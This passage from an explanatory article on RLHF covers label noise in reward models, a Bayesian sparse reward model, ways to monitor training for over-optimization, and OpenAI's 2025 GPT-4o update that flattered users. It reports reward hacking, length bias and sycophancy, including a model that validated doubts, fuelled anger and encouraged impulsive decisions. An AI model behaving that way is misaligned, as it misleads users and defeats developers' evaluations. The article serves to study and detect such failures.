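where $c$ is a constant. The theorem requires at least 25 samples and 64 dimensions, clusters that point in sufficiently different directions, and training that stops before the loss has changed too much.

With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is about 0.06 for $\gamma = 1/4$ and 0.00004 for $\gamma = 1/2$, so moderately tight clusters allow near-perfect accuracy. The second formula describes how close to 50% the flip rate can get before the guarantee fails. Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 narrows the range of unsafe flip rates below 50% by a factor of 2.6. When the clusters are looser or closer together, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2e)^2)$, ignoring logarithmic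 factors, so the flip rate has the same effect here as in the earlier calculation for close pairs.

Im and Li checked the pattern by training Llama models on statements about AI behaviour. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on a topic whose two kinds of statement were far apart in the model's representation than on one where they were closer. An 8-billion-parameter version already trained to follow instructions separated the statements best and was the most robust to flipped labels, while a 3-billion-parameter version did worst. They suggest measuring this separation before training and using a corrected loss where it is poor.

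Flipped labels can therefore do little damage when the distinction is easy to learn, even if the same flip rate ruins training on a subtle one. But the theorem is about ranking new pairs like those in the training data. It doesn't cover policies that keep generating new responses to raise a learned score, where over-optimization is most likely, or flips that depend on features such as length.

### A reward model with sparse factors

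Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model instead. An ordinary reward model adds up many internal features, each with a positive or negative weight. Their version describes a response by a list of factors $\theta$, which can't be negative, and gives each factor a weight in a shared list $\Phi$, which can't be negative either:

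$$r(x,y) = \theta^{\top}\Phi$$

Training pushes most entries in both lists toward zero. If a factor responds to a misleading feature, such as a particular layout, a weight near zero stops it from affecting the score. Both lists are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, which lets the reward model represent uncertainty.

The table gives accuracies for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 comparisons. GRM is a competing method that regularizes the reward model's internal features.

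| Reward model | Held-out pairs, no added flips | Held-out pairs, 25% flips | RewardBench, no added flips | RewardBench, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 68.8% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| GRM | 71.5% | 71.1% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2% | 71.8% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

The Bayesian reward model leads in every column, but flipped labels lowered its RewardBench score by 4.9 points, a larger drop than either of the others had. It seems to be a better reward model in general rather than one that specifically resists label errors. With 400,000 comparisons and 25% of labels flipped, GRM was slightly ahead on held-out pairs, by 75.3% to 74.4%.

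The method also reduced the correlation between length and learned score from 0.488 to 0.123 on a set of pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. But accuracy on those pairs only rose from 33.6% to about 36%, so the reward model still scored the worse response higher in nearly two-thirds of them.

Duan and colleagues also trained two policies with PPO, but their reward model was fitted to a higher-quality dataset without added flips, so the results provide little evidence about label noise. The paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over eight benchmarks, but the gains calculated from its individual scores average 7.5 and 0.2. Most of the first policy's gain comes from one trivia test, and the second policy got worse on three of the eight benchmarks. Two experts compared the first policy with its starting model on 50 prompts. One preferred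 the trained policy by 52% to 42% and the other by 50% to 20%. This is mildly encouraging, but the paper doesn't include a comparison with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

### When approval taught a model to flatter

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a commercial model trained on feedback that favoured agreement with the user, a kind of error that none of these experiments used. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

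The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The ratings were of single responses, not comparisons, and other changes in the update may have contributed. But the mechanism is the same as for length: agreement is easy to produce in almost any conversation, so even a small bonus for it can change the policy's behaviour across many conversations.

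OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and a trial with a small share of users had gone well. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the model anyway. Users who like being flattered will also favour the flattering model in a trial, so a user trial repeats the error.

### What to watch during training

The basic check compares the learned reward with fresh human judgements. The developer saves the policy at regular intervals and asks people to compare its responses with the starting model's. The prompts come from outside the training set, and the raters don't know which model wrote which response. With DPO, the average implicit reward of newly written responses can stand in for the learned reward. The checks need to be frequent. In AlpacaFarm, PPO's performance peaked after 40 to 80 steps, so a single check at step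 200 would have missed the peak.

With 400 comparisons, a win rate is accurate to within about 5 points, so a fall from 61% to 57% could be due to chance. Comparing the two versions directly on the same prompts is more informative. If the later version wins fewer than 45% of 400 comparisons, chance is an unlikely explanation.

New judgements don't help if the new annotators share the old ones' biases, so some should come from people with the time and knowledge to check facts. The developer should also measure the effect of length. Dubois and colleagues found that people preferred the longer response 62% of the time and that average length rose from 278 characters to 570 with best-of-16 sampling. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model answered in one sentence, while a PPO policy trained on human labels wrote a paragraph that included a false reference to "Mayor Otto von Bismarck".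 Longer answers can be better, so the developer should calculate the win rate among pairs of similar length. If the win rate is 60% overall but 50% among those pairs, length probably explains the gain.

To measure how readily the policy agrees with users, the developer can ask each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong answer, and count how often the policy abandons a correct answer. The test should also include users who state the right answer, because otherwise a policy that contradicts every user would pass.

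Here is how an invented training run might look:

| Step | Learned reward | Human win rate against the starting model | Average length in words | Correct answers abandoned when the user disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 120 | 4% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 58% | 150 | 5% |
| 80 | 1.4 | 61% | 190 | 8% |
| 120 | 1.8 | 57% | 260 | 15% |

The learned reward and the win rate diverge after step 80. The fall in the win rate alone might be chance, but length and flattery are both rising quickly, so the developer should stop training and compare the versions from steps 80 and 120 directly. If the step 80 version wins, she should go back to it, or to step 40 if users will rely on the model for corrections. Resuming training from there with the same reward model would probably produce the same result. Before resuming, she needs new comparisons from annotators who carefully check the responses the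 policy now writes, including long and flattering ones.
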